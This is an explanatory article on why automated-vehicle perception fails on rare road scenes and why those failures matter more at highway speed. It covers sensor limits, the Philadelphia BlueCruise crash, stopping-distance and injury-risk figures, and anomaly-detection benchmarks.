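# Perception failures in rare driving scenes, and why they matter more at highway speeds

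## How an automated vehicle perceives the road, and what counts as an edge case

An automated vehicle uses its sensors to build a picture of the road many times a second, then chooses a path and speed to fit that picture. The sensors and the software that interprets their signals form its perception system. In ordinary traffic the picture is usually good enough. Most errors occur in scenes that are rare, odd or hard to make out, such as a mattress in the lane or a row of cones that contradicts the painted lines. At highway speed (about 55 mph, or 90 km/h, and above), there is little time to correct them.

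Driver-assistance systems and driverless vehicles both use this technology. A driver-assistance system steers, accelerates and brakes while a person at the wheel watches the road and stays responsible. A driverless vehicle, such as a robotaxi, drives without anyone in that role.

### What the sensors measure

A camera records colour, shape and texture. Software can use its images to read a sign or tell a brake light from a reflector, but it has to infer distance, because a single image doesn't measure it directly. Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo. An echo from a car 60 m (197 ft) away comes back after 0.4 millionths of a second, and the shift in its frequency shows how fast the gap is closing. Radar works in the dark, but its picture is coarse. Lidar times laser pulses in the same way. Each returning pulse fixes one point in space, and many thousands of points together trace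 an object's outline in three dimensions.

Developers disagree about how many of these sensors a car needs. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) contrasts Waymo's robotaxis, which carry all three, with Tesla's, which rely on cameras alone. The paper puts the hardware cost of a Waymo vehicle at roughly ten times that of a comparable Tesla.

Many systems also carry a stored map of lane geometry, signs and speed limits, accurate enough for the vehicle to work out its own position by matching sensor data against it. With the map, the software does not have to detect every lane from scratch, but the map can be out of date.

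### One parked car, from echo to brake

Suppose a car is stopped in the lane ahead. In the classic design, a chain of separate programs processes the sensor data. Detection software first picks out a patch of the camera image, or a cluster of radar or lidar points, as an object. Classification software then labels the object "car" and gives the label a confidence score. If the vehicle has several sensors, a step called fusion combines their data.

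Tracking then links detections from one frame to the next, which filters out detections that appear in only one frame and gives an estimate of the object's position and speed. The radar's speed reading is useful for moving traffic but does little to distinguish a parked car from signs, bridges and guardrails, because they all approach a vehicle travelling at 70 mph (113 km/h) at that same speed. Prediction forecasts the next few seconds, in which the parked car will probably stay where it is, though it might pull out. The planner chooses whether to brake or change lanes, and the control software turns that choice into brake pressure and steering angle.

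Each program passes the next only a short summary, typically a position, a speed and a few similar figures. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), which proposes a combined camera and lidar network, notes that errors therefore build up along the chain. If the detector places the parked car half a lane too far to the right, the planner receives a summary that shows a clear road and contains nothing to reveal the mistake.

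Data from a crash on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia on March 3, 2024 show such a chain in operation. A Ford Mustang Mach-E, running Ford's hands-free driver-assistance system BlueCruise at about 72 mph (116 km/h), hit a Hyundai Elantra stopped in its lane at night. Two people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reproduces the output of the car's camera-radar fusion at 0.2-second intervals. Two seconds before impact, the software was tracking a moving vehicle 71 m (233 ft) ahead and well to the right, probably one that had just swerved around the Elantra. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, it listed no vehicle. At 0.4 seconds, it listed the Elantra, correctly marked as stationary, 15 m (49 ft) away, with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5.

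Automatic emergency braking required a 5 and never engaged, and the software requested a collision warning only in the last fifth of a second. The driver did not brake either, which investigators attributed to alcohol and probably phone use. The recording includes data only on the vehicle directly ahead in the lane, so it cannot show whether the system had a weaker detection of the Elantra earlier.

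Engineers set a confidence threshold to balance two kinds of error. A missed detection is a real hazard that the system reports too late or not at all. A false alarm is a report of a hazard that doesn't exist, and when the car brakes for one, drivers call it phantom braking. Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. The NTSB notes that because overpasses and bridge supports also return strong radar echoes, manufacturers may delay or withhold emergency braking for a stationary object that only radar has detected.

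### When one network does it all

Many developers are replacing this chain with an end-to-end network, which takes in sensor data and outputs steering and acceleration, or a path to follow. Training adjusts the whole network together, so an error in the driving action changes even the earliest image-processing layers. Tesla made the switch with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software in 2024. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, networks trained on enough fleet data respond sensibly to construction zones and emergency vehicles without being programmed to. They concede that a network that copies human drivers stays weak where examples are sparse, which is why developers add a second round of training on rare and simulated scenes.

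*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded and argues that most such systems keep a good deal of internal structure. According to *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), some networks skip object detection and motion prediction altogether, while others learn to detect objects and estimate depth as side tasks. Intermediate results matter after a crash. Those left by a chain of separate programs, like the "no vehicle" entries from Philadelphia, help investigators find the stage at fault. A network without such outputs may leave only the sensor recordings and the steering command.

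### Who is driving, and where

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that regulators and manufacturers use, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises constantly. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under limited conditions but may issue a takeover request, a warning that the human must resume driving. A Level 4 system does not depend on the human to take over. Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* reproduces an older SAE wording, in which a Level 4 system drives "even if a human driver does not respond appropriately to a request to intervene".

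An automation level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can operate at Level 2 on the highway and Level 0 on a side street. Automatic emergency braking is not part of the scheme because it acts only momentarily. The Ford in Philadelphia had both a Level 2 system and a separate automatic emergency braking system. Marketing terms such as "L2++", used for systems that can drive almost a whole trip under supervision, do not change the driver's duty to watch the road.

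The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which a developer has built a feature. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the narrow example of a Level 2 assistant for freeway traffic jams. Ford limits hands-free BlueCruise to what it calls Blue Zones, limited-access highways for which it has detailed maps. A system can still fail in a scene inside its domain. The Philadelphia crash happened on a Blue Zone road, in a work zone that Ford's rules did not exclude, and the car's map still listed a speed limit of 55 mph (89 km/h) where the signs showed 45 mph (72 km/h).

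### What counts as an edge case

An edge case is, roughly, a scene at or beyond the limits of what a system was built and trained to handle. Much of the research uses the term "corner case" instead. Researchers agree on little beyond this rough definition, because some define such cases by the scene and others by the data.

The scene-based tradition grew out of software testing. Researchers list situations that are known to be difficult, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, and test the system on each. The risk in that example is familiar. A system may have trained on thousands of pedestrians and parked cars and still have too little time to stop. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that such lists reflect what people find difficult and ignore what a given system has learned. One earlier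 list counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, they point out, although the Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler operated only in traffic jams. (Two of the three worked at BMW.)

Their alternative starts from the training data. Let x be a sensor reading, such as one camera image, and y its correct label. Then x is a corner case if

P(x, y) ≈ 0,

where P is the distribution of readings and labels in the training set. In plain words, the system has met almost nothing like it. The definition covers two situations that call for different remedies.

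In a semantic corner case, the object is new, such as an unfamiliar animal on an otherwise normal, sunny road. Most of the image resembles the training data, but the patch showing the animal does not, and the training data contains almost no examples with the correct label, so P(y) ≈ 0. In a covariate corner case, the object is familiar but the conditions are new, as when a system trained only in clear weather encounters an ordinary car in fog. Many training images are labeled "car", so P(y) > 0, but the image as a whole resembles none of them, so P(x) ≈ 0.

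The same fog is therefore a corner case for one developer and routine for another, and it stops being a corner case once the training set includes enough of it. The definition also misses the pedestrian behind the parked car, as Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge, because nothing in the image is unfamiliar. The image lacks the information that matters, so a safe response depends on prior knowledge, such as that children may run out between parked cars. Schmidt and colleagues' method judges one image at a time and does not solve this problem.

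Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, gives a similar but broader definition in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. He defines edge cases as things that the training data lack or under-represent, including new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a stop sign, a pole and a person are all common, but the vehicle should respond differently depending on how they are combined. If the person is resting a hand on a fixed signpost, the vehicle should stop, let them cross if they mean to, and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the vehicle should stay put until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

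Under this definition, an edge case need not be rare in the world. Winter coats are common, but a system trained only on summer scenes was not trained on them. A developer's "edge case" may therefore be an ordinary scene to everyone else on the road, and Koopman complains that companies use the term to dismiss embarrassing incidents. In a July letter, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) likewise told driverless developers that emergency scenes are not rare or extreme "edge cases". The two uses of the term do not really conflict, because a scene can be common on the road and scarce in the data. When that happens, the fault lies with how the developer chose the data.

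Koopman goes further and holds that, equipment defects aside, any mistake by an automated vehicle shows by definition that it has met an edge case. That is hard to accept as it stands, because if every error counts as an edge case, the term no longer explains any of them and obscures which ones have little to do with missing examples.

Rare driving scenes form a long tail, a very large number of scene types that are each rare but together occur often enough to matter. Developers therefore cannot simply collect all the missing scenes. Koopman compares the problem to studying a lottery by recording the results of a million tickets. At odds of 1 in 292 million, the sample would almost certainly contain no grand prize, the outcome that matters most to the players. Severe crashes are also rare per mile, so a sample of driving data could miss them in much the same way.

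### Three ways to fail

In a report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) divides automated driving into perception, decision or path planning, and execution. Dividing perception further into seeing and understanding helps trace failures in rare scenes.

A perception system can miss a hazard entirely because its sensors or detector register nothing there. It can also detect an object but misinterpret it, such as by treating a hand-held stop sign as a permanent one. Koopman describes an early perception system that had trouble with people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had not included rain or construction zones. A system with gaps like these may learn to treat anything yellow as a road sign.

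An automated vehicle can also perceive a scene correctly and still choose the wrong action. In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 2,201 work zones in simulation from dashcam videos and gave planning software the true position of every object. They kept only scenes in which a replay of the human driver's path scored above 90 on a 100-point scale. The best planner, which combined learned and hand-written rules, averaged 57.5, a purely rule-based one averaged 53.0, and the purely learned ones averaged between 17.7 and 32.7. The planners often failed to make the lane changes that the temporary layout required. These were research planners trained on ordinary traffic, so their scores are weak evidence about any product on sale. Still, a better sensor would not have helped them, and the rule-based planner's low score suggests that missing training data does not explain every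 mistake.

Some in the industry expect choosing what to do to be harder than perceiving the scene. Ed Olson, who runs the automated-vehicle company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that general-purpose vision software copes fairly well with oddities such as a person carrying a disco ball down the street, but that scenes that require reasoning about human behaviour are trickier.

Real crashes usually involve more than one of these failures. In Philadelphia, the camera software failed to detect any threat. The radar probably did detect the Elantra by 0.4 seconds before impact, but the fusion software failed to interpret that evidence correctly and gave it a confidence of zero. Engineers had decided long before that only a confidence of 5 could trigger emergency braking. A lower threshold would have made little difference at that point, because the Ford was traveling at 72 mph and full braking for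 0.4 seconds takes only about 9 mph (14 km/h) off a car's speed.

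## What speed changes: distance, time and the force of a crash

The Ford's software in Philadelphia did not list the stopped Elantra until the two cars were 15 m (49 ft) apart. A car traveling at 25 mph (40 km/h) can almost stop in that distance. At the Ford's speed of 72 mph (116 km/h), a car needs about 102 m (335 ft), so the system would have had to confirm the Elantra roughly 3.2 seconds before impact instead of 0.4.

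### How far a car travels before it stops

A stop has two parts. Between the moment when the system becomes sure of a hazard and the moment when the brakes take hold, the car keeps its speed v for a delay t and covers a distance vt. It then slows at a steady rate a. Braking to a halt takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/2a. The stopping distance is therefore

d = vt + v²/2a.

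The distance a car travels before it starts braking grows in proportion to its speed, while the braking distance grows with the square of its speed. Going from 25 to 65 mph (40 to 105 km/h) multiplies the speed by 2.6 and the braking distance by 6.8.

The table uses a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², which is firm but less than good tyres can manage on dry asphalt. The wet-road and truck rows use 4 m/s², and the truck row also doubles the delay to one second because air brakes take time to build up pressure. A well-kept truck can brake harder than 4 m/s² in a test, but one with worn or overheated brakes may not reach that rate.

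| | 25 mph (40 km/h) | 45 mph (72 km/h) | 65 mph (105 km/h) | 75 mph (121 km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, dry road | 16 m (52 ft) | 44 m (144 ft) | 85 m (279 ft) | 110 m (362 ft) |
| Car, wet road | 21 m (70 ft) | 61 m (199 ft) | 120 m (394 ft) | 157 m (516 ft) |
| Loaded truck, dry road | 27 m (88 ft) | 71 m (232 ft) | 135 m (442 ft) | 174 m (571 ft) |

Half a second is a reasonable reaction time to assume for a system that is working well. It has to cover the few sensor frames that confirm an object, the planner's decision and the brakes' response. At 65 mph, each further tenth of a second adds 2.9 m (10 ft) to the stopping distance.

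The supervising driver of a Level 2 car is slower to brake. If the driver is watching the road, spots the hazard and needs 1.5 seconds to get the brakes working, the dry-road stop from 65 mph grows from 85 m to 114 m (374 ft).

### The same late detection at two speeds

Suppose the system recognizes an object in the lane at 60 m (197 ft). At 25 mph the car stops with 44 m to spare. At 65 mph it doesn't stop in time, and its speed when it arrives follows from the same assumptions. If D is the detection distance, the car has D − vt left for braking, and it hits the object at

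v_impact = √(v² − 2a(D − vt)).

At 65 mph, v is 29.1 m/s. The car travels 14.5 m during the delay and brakes over the remaining 45.5 m, so the formula gives an impact speed of 17.3 m/s, or about 39 mph (62 km/h). At 75 mph, the car hits at 55 mph (89 km/h) with the same detection, so travelling 10 mph faster adds 16 mph to the impact speed. The loaded truck, starting from 65 mph, also hits at about 55 mph.

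Braking takes the same amount off v² with every metre, so a car loses much of its speed in the last few metres before it stops. A small shortfall in distance therefore leaves a surprisingly high impact speed. A car at 65 mph that recognizes the object at 80 m (262 ft), only 5 m too late to stop, hits it at 17 mph (28 km/h).

Solving the formula for speed gives the highest speed at which a vehicle can stop within a given detection distance. For 60 m on a dry road, that speed is 54 mph (86 km/h). The same system can therefore stop the vehicle in time at town speeds but not at 65 mph.

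Steering around the object is sometimes better than braking. A car that accelerates sideways at 3 m/s², then slows its sideways motion at the same rate, takes 1.6 seconds to move over 2 m (7 ft). With the delay included, it travels 62 m (203 ft) at 65 mph, which is less than it needs to stop. At 25 mph, the swerve takes 24 m (79 ft), while braking takes 16 m. But a swerve is safe only if the system has correctly detected that the space beside the object is empty and has accurately located the object's edge, and both are harder to do from far away.

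### Less evidence at the distance that matters

To stop in time from 65 mph, a car must recognize an object more than five times as far away as at 25 mph. Its sensors collect much less information about an object at that distance.

A camera with 3,840 pixels across a 60-degree view has 64 pixels per degree. In its image, a box 0.5 m (20 in) wide spans about 115 pixels at 16 m and 22 at 85 m. Its height shrinks by the same proportion, so the box covers about 13,000 pixels at 16 m but fewer than 500 at 85 m. If the software halves the resolution to save computing time, the box at 85 m is 11 pixels wide.

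For lidar, assume pulses 0.1 degrees apart horizontally and 0.2 degrees vertically. The number of points on the box falls with the square of the distance:

| Vehicle and speed | Distance needed to stop | Width of the box in the image | Lidar points on the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 25 mph (40 km/h) | 16 m (52 ft) | 115 pixels | 160 |
| Car, 45 mph (72 km/h) | 44 m (144 ft) | 42 pixels | 21 |
| Car, 65 mph (105 km/h) | 85 m (279 ft) | 22 pixels | 6 |
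| Car, 75 mph (121 km/h) | 110 m (362 ft) | 17 pixels | 3 |
| Loaded truck, 65 mph (105 km/h) | 135 m (442 ft) | 14 pixels | 2 |

Six points from a 0.5 m cube might be enough to show that something is there, but hardly enough to identify it. Flatter debris is harder to detect. At 85 m, the rows of lidar points are 0.3 m (12 in) apart, so a piece of tyre tread 0.2 m (8 in) high can lie between two rows and return nothing in that scan. Later scans may detect it as the car moves and pitches. At ten scans a second, a car travelling at 65 mph gets 2.9 m closer between scans.

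Radar signals weaken even faster, with the fourth power of distance, because the wave spreads out both on the way to the object and on the way back. An object's echo is about 800 times weaker at 85 m than at 16 m. Radar also locates objects less precisely at longer range, because one degree of angle is 0.3 m (1 ft) wide at 16 m and 1.5 m (5 ft) wide at 85 m. If a radar can separate objects only when they are at least a few degrees apart, its echoes from 85 m may not show whether an object is in the lane or on the shoulder.

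Companies advertise sensor ranges that seem long compared with these distances. Hesai, a Chinese lidar maker, rates its AT128, the lidar whose pulse spacing is used above, at 200 m (656 ft) for a surface that reflects 10% of the light. Waymo says that the sensors on its sixth-generation robotaxi reach up to 500 m (1,640 ft). Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, claims more than 450 m (1,476 ft) for its own lidar. TuSimple advertised 1,000 m (3,281 ft) for its camera-equipped trucks before it left that business.

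Aurora's figure is more than three times the distance the loaded truck in the table needs to stop from 65 mph, but a range rating usually means only that the sensor can pick up a return from some target at that distance, often a large or bright one. Detection distance, as used here, depends on the object and on how much evidence the software needs before it acts. At 450 m, pulses 0.1 degrees apart land 0.8 m (31 in) from each other, so they would often miss the 0.5 m box. Long-range lidars space their pulses more closely for this reason. A claim about trucks, cars or pedestrians at 450 m therefore does not establish how far away the same vehicle can recognize a strip of tyre. Fog shortens all of these distances by washing out contrast.

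### Impact speed and injury

A pedestrian's risk of death rises steeply over a fairly narrow range of speeds. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, fitted risk curves to 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit someone aged 16 or older. Most happened in Michigan between 2015 and 2022, and the rest came from California, New Jersey and Texas. Crash databases overrepresent severe cases, so the researchers weighted their data to match the national mix of injuries.

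| Risk of death | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 31 mph (50 km/h) |
| 25% | 37 mph (59 km/h) |
| 50% | 42 mph (68 km/h) |
| 75% | 48 mph (77 km/h) |
| 90% | 53 mph (86 km/h) |

The risk of serious injury or death reached 50% at only 30 mph (49 km/h). With the late detection at 60 m, a car that was travelling at 65 mph hits a pedestrian at 39 mph, which on these curves carries a risk of death of about 30%. A car that was travelling at 75 mph hits at 55 mph, which raises the risk to above 90%.

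The curve is less certain at highway speeds because relatively few cases support it there. Three-quarters of the crashes happened at 61 km/h (38 mph) or below. Each additional km/h multiplied the odds of death by 1.13 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.20). Over 10 km/h (6 mph), that compounds to a factor of about 3.4, or 2.4 to 6.2 using the ends of the interval.

Older data show a similar risk at high speeds. Tefft's *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (2013) used US crashes from 1994 to 1998 and put the 50% risk of death at 41 mph (65 km/h), though it put the 10% risk at a lower speed than the newer data did, 24 mph (39 km/h). Monfort and Mueller found that Americans faced the same risk at speeds 20% to 40% lower than in recent German curves. Taller vehicles probably explain much of that gap, since the American curve for a car of median height roughly matched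 the German one. In a 35 mph (56 km/h) crash, the estimated risk of serious injury or death was 52% if the vehicle's front was as high as the median car's and 90% if it was as high as the median pickup's.

On a freeway, the object ahead is more often another vehicle, so weight matters as well as speed. When a car hits a stopped car of equal weight at 39 mph and the two move off together, each changes speed by about 20 mph (31 km/h). A loaded truck at the US legal limit of 80,000 lb (36 t) weighs about 20 times as much as a car. If it hits a stopped car at 55 mph, it barely slows and pushes the car forward at about 52 mph (84 km/h).

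These figures concern crashes that have already happened. Speed also affects how many happen, and Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019), in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, measured the two effects together. They pooled studies from 13 countries in which a new speed limit or stricter enforcement had changed the average speed of traffic. In their main model, the number of deaths changes as

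deaths after / deaths before = (speed after / speed before)^5.5.

The exponent for injury crashes is 3.9. If average speed rises from 65 to 70 mph (105 to 113 km/h), the model predicts 50% more deaths and 34% more injury crashes.

That example relies on limited evidence. The exponent for deaths rests on 18 estimates, and the value of 5.5 comes from an analysis restricted to roads where traffic began at 95 km/h (59 mph) or less. Including faster roads raised it to 6.7, but those data implied that slowing traffic from 125 to 95 km/h (78 to 59 mph) would almost eliminate deaths, which Elvik and colleagues judged implausible. A second model, in which each additional km/h raises deaths by a fixed percentage, fitted the data about as well and predicts 90% more deaths for the same 5 mph increase. The evidence that higher speeds increase deaths is strong, but the size of the increase at highway speeds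 is much less certain. *The power model of the relationship between speed and road safety*, an earlier review of 526 estimates, found that changes in speed matter more on rural roads and freeways than in towns.

Elvik and colleagues found no sign in data from after 2000 that better cars have weakened the link between speed and harm, and they suggest that safety technology may even strengthen it. A car without emergency brake assistance may crash at both 50 and 55 km/h (31 and 34 mph), whereas a car with it may stop in time only at the lower speed. They suggest this cautiously, from a handful of data points, but the 60 m example shows the same pattern. The system prevents the crash below 54 mph and can only make it less severe above that speed.

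### Why freeways are still safer per mile

Even so, freeways are not the most dangerous roads for human drivers. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) puts US road deaths in 2025 at 36,640, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. About 13% of those deaths (4,636) occurred on interstates, the core of the freeway network, and 37% (13,551) on urban arterials, the busy main roads with traffic lights and driveways.

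Interstates carry about a quarter of the country's traffic, so their death rate per mile is roughly half the average. Older Federal Highway Administration figures give the rates directly and show a similar ratio. In 2014, rural Interstates had 0.77 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.80 on all rural roads, and urban Interstates had 0.44, compared with 0.73 on all urban roads.

Road design accounts for much of the difference. On a freeway, opposing traffic runs on a separate carriageway, ramps replace crossings, and pedestrians and cyclists are mostly absent. Crashes at intersections and driveways killed 11,764 people in 2024, 30% of all road deaths, according to NHTSA's *Rural/Urban Traffic Fatalities* (2026). Freeways remove nearly all of those conflicts. Perception is also easier there because fewer kinds of road user appear and most move in the same direction.

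Highway speeds are more dangerous on roads that lack a freeway's design. In 2024, 72% of drivers in fatal rural crashes were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph (89 km/h) or more, and many such roads have oncoming traffic in the next lane. The death rate was 1.56 per 100 million miles in rural areas, compared with 1.01 in urban areas. A driver who turns on a Level 2 system at highway speed on a two-lane country road needs as much distance to stop as on a freeway, but has few of a freeway's protections.

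The low freeway rate also reflects what people are good at. An alert driver rarely mistakes a stopped car for an overpass, so the rate is a poor guide to the safety of a machine that sometimes does. Comparing driverless fleets with human drivers requires the fleets' own crash records.

### Why stopping in the lane is no refuge

On a 25 mph street, a driverless car that can't make sense of a scene can simply stop. This blocks traffic, but the vehicles behind can usually stop too. If the car stops in a live freeway lane, it becomes the kind of obstacle that both human drivers and automated systems struggle with.

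The first danger comes from the vehicle directly behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 65 mph, one second (29 m, or 95 ft) apart, and the leading car brakes at 6 m/s². If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide at a closing speed of 20 mph (32 km/h). With a two-second gap, the driver behind stops in time.

Once the car is stationary, drivers who arrive later may hit it. They approach at full speed, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 114 m to stop. They also have to realize that the car isn't moving, which is difficult from that distance because its image hardly grows at first. A 1.8 m (6 ft) wide car spans 0.7 degrees of the view at 150 m (492 ft) and only 0.9 degrees at 114 m, 1.2 seconds later. A vehicle in between may also hide the car until that vehicle swerves away, as probably happened in Philadelphia.

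A driverless vehicle on a freeway therefore needs a better fallback, such as keeping enough sensors and computing power working to reach the shoulder or the next exit. Engineers call this a minimal risk maneuver. It takes much longer than a stop, and at 65 mph the vehicle travels another 290 m (953 ft) for every ten seconds it spends looking for a safe place.

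## Objects the system has not learned to recognize

The software may fail to recognize an object even when the sensors collect plenty of evidence about it. Most detectors learn a fixed list of classes, such as car, truck, pedestrian and cyclist, from images that people have labelled. A mattress, a loose wheel or an overturned trailer is usually not on the list. Each is what Schmidt and colleagues call a semantic corner case.

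### Why the object gets the wrong label or none

A classifier gives each class k a raw score z_k and typically converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The probabilities always add up to 1 across the listed classes and "background", which covers everything the detector should ignore, so none is left for "some other object". Suppose an overturned trailer gets raw scores of 6 for truck, 3 for car, 2 for background and 0 for pedestrian. Softmax turns these into a 93% probability of "truck". If every raw score were five points lower, the evidence for each class would be much weaker, but the probability would still be 93%, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. "Truck" can therefore get a high probability even when it fits badly, as long as the other options fit much worse.

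Some detectors score each class separately, so an unfamiliar object can score low on all of them. The software then discards it, as it discards background. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in a common research test. A detector trained on driving scenes was run on everyday photographs of other things. In one set, it drew no box in 59% of the images. Many of those photographs look nothing like a road, so the figure doesn't apply to traffic.

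*Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) reports that detectors located unknown objects more easily when they resembled a known class, but were also more likely to mislabel them, for example by labelling a zebra "horse". On a road, a detector is more likely to mislabel an overturned trailer and to miss a mattress. The car can still brake for a mislabelled object, but the wrong label affects how the software expects the object to move.

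### Scoring how unfamiliar something looks

Developers can add an out-of-distribution score, which estimates how unlike the training data an input is. The software raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The simplest version is 1 minus the highest class probability, but the trailer above would score only 0.07. The network's raw class scores work better because they distinguish strong evidence from weak. Some developers also train the network on street scenes with unrelated objects pasted in.

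PixOOD, one of the leading methods, needs no examples of hazards. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The software cuts the image into small patches, and a pretrained network converts each patch into a list of numbers. During training, the software condenses each class, such as road, into 1,000 typical patches. For a new patch, it measures the distance to the nearest typical patch of each class, combines this with the class's raw score, and compares the result with those of real patches of that class. If a patch fits "road" better than only 2% of real road patches, and fits every other class even worse, its anomaly score is 0.98.

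All such scores depend on what counts as unfamiliar. Mu, Chen and Xu (*LARAD*, 2026) note that a traffic cone or rubbish bin looks normal, so a method that responds to strange textures may ignore one lying in the lane. They made more than 6,000 training images by moving ordinary roadside objects onto the road. Their system still raised false alarms over a carriage and some distant mountains, neither of which resembled its training scenes.

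A score attached to an object detector applies only to boxes the detector has already drawn, so it can't flag an object the detector missed. Methods that score every pixel avoid this problem.

### What the usual measures count

Researchers mostly report average precision and FPR95. Average precision summarizes how well the scores rank hazards above everything else. FPR95, the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, is the share of harmless pixels the software flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of hazard pixels.

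Suppose an image has ten patches, two showing a tyre and eight showing road, and the tyre patches rank first and fourth by anomaly score. If the software flags only the top patch, precision is 100%, because the one alarm is correct. To catch both tyre patches, it has to flag four, and precision falls to 50%. The average precision is the mean of these two values, 75%. With only two tyre patches, 95% detection requires catching both. That also flags two of the eight road patches, so the false-alarm rate is 25%.

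A real frame contains far more road than obstacle. Suppose it has 500,000 road pixels and 500 obstacle pixels, roughly what a half-metre box covers at 85 m (279 ft). Software that detects 95% of the obstacle pixels flags 475 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags 5,000 road pixels, so only about 9% of the flagged pixels belong to the obstacle.

Counting pixels also gives nearby objects more weight. If a test set contains one such box at 16 m (52 ft) and another at 85 m, the near one accounts for more than 96% of the obstacle pixels. Software that finds the near box and misses the far one still passes the 95% mark. Some benchmarks therefore add measures that count objects instead of pixels.

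### Benchmark scores up to mid-2026

The standard tests are now several years old. Lost and Found (2016) consists of photographs of small obstacles placed on roads. Fishyscapes (2021) reuses some of them and adds street scenes with pasted-in objects. SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) has one track for unfamiliar objects of many sizes and another for obstacles on the road surface, while CODA (2022) tests detectors that draw boxes. Average precision on the pixel-based tests has risen sharply, as the results compiled by Mu and colleagues show:

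| Benchmark | Earlier result | Best result | False-alarm rate of the best method at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 49.1% (PEBAL, 2022) | 96.6% (LARAD, 2026) | 2.5% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | 5.0% (PEBAL, 2022) | 95.3% (MultiShiftSeg, 2024) | 0.07% |
| RoadAnomaly | 45.1% (PEBAL, 2022) | 96.4% (PixOOD, 2026) | 4.3% |
| Fishyscapes Static | 48.7% (SML, 2021) | 98.0% (LARAD, 2026) | 0.04% |
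| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 36.6% (SML, 2021) | 93.6% (PixOOD, 2026) | 0.5% |

No method is best on every benchmark. PixOOD leads on the small obstacles of Fishyscapes Lost and Found but scores only 68.9% on the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track, with a false-alarm rate of 54%. LARAD leads on that track but drops to 77.8% on the small obstacles. Mu and colleagues attribute the drop to LARAD's reliance on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated objects. Most debris looks that small from the distance a car needs to brake at highway speed.

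Object-level scores are lower too. Mask2Anomaly, an older method, scores 93.3% on the obstacle track when measured by pixels, but *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports 69.8% for it on a measure that counts objects.

The benchmarks also simplify the task by scoring only pixels on the road and pavement. Scored this way, de Martino and colleagues' version of PixOOD had an average precision of 87.5% on Lost and Found. On the full image it fell to 0.2%, because the software raised many false alarms over buildings, plants and other things beside the road. A car could ignore alarms outside its lane, but it would first have to estimate where the road is, and an unfamiliar object can cause errors in that estimate too.

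Detectors also have to trade image detail for speed. LARAD takes 0.073 seconds per frame on a desktop graphics card, during which a car at 65 mph (105 km/h) travels 2.1 m (7 ft). An older method that uses a second large model takes 0.28 seconds, or 8 m (26 ft) of travel. De Martino and colleagues got PixOOD down to 0.013 seconds on a computer small enough for a vehicle, but only by shrinking the image to 640 pixels across. If a car's 3,840-pixel camera image is shrunk that far, a half-metre box at 85 m is less than 4 pixels wide. PixOOD processes the image in patches 14 pixels wide, so the box fills about 7% of a patch and road fills the rest.

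### Detecting an obstacle without naming it

A car can avoid a mattress without identifying it, so generic obstacle detectors learn to separate objects from background without classifying them. In *Beyond Known Objects*, Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026) report that ordinary detectors already contain useful cues for this because they were trained on many kinds of object. Using those cues, their method found unknown objects better than methods that need extensive retraining.

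An occupancy network divides the space around the car into cells and predicts which ones are filled, whether by a trailer or a mattress. But the network still learns from labelled scenes, and it can't represent anything much finer than its cells. If the cells are 0.4 m (16 in) high, a strip of tyre 0.2 m (8 in) high fills at most half of one, and the network may merge it with the road.

Software can find obstacles in lidar data without any training. It removes the points that lie on the road surface and groups the remaining points that are close together into possible obstacles. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of systems for railway crossings, notes that this method assumes nearly flat ground. That is reasonable at a crossing but less so on a highway. If the road's grade is one percentage point steeper than the software assumes, the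 surface at 85 m is 0.85 m (33 in) higher than expected, and the software may mistake the road for an obstacle. Fitting the ground in short sections reduces the error but requires enough points on the distant road.

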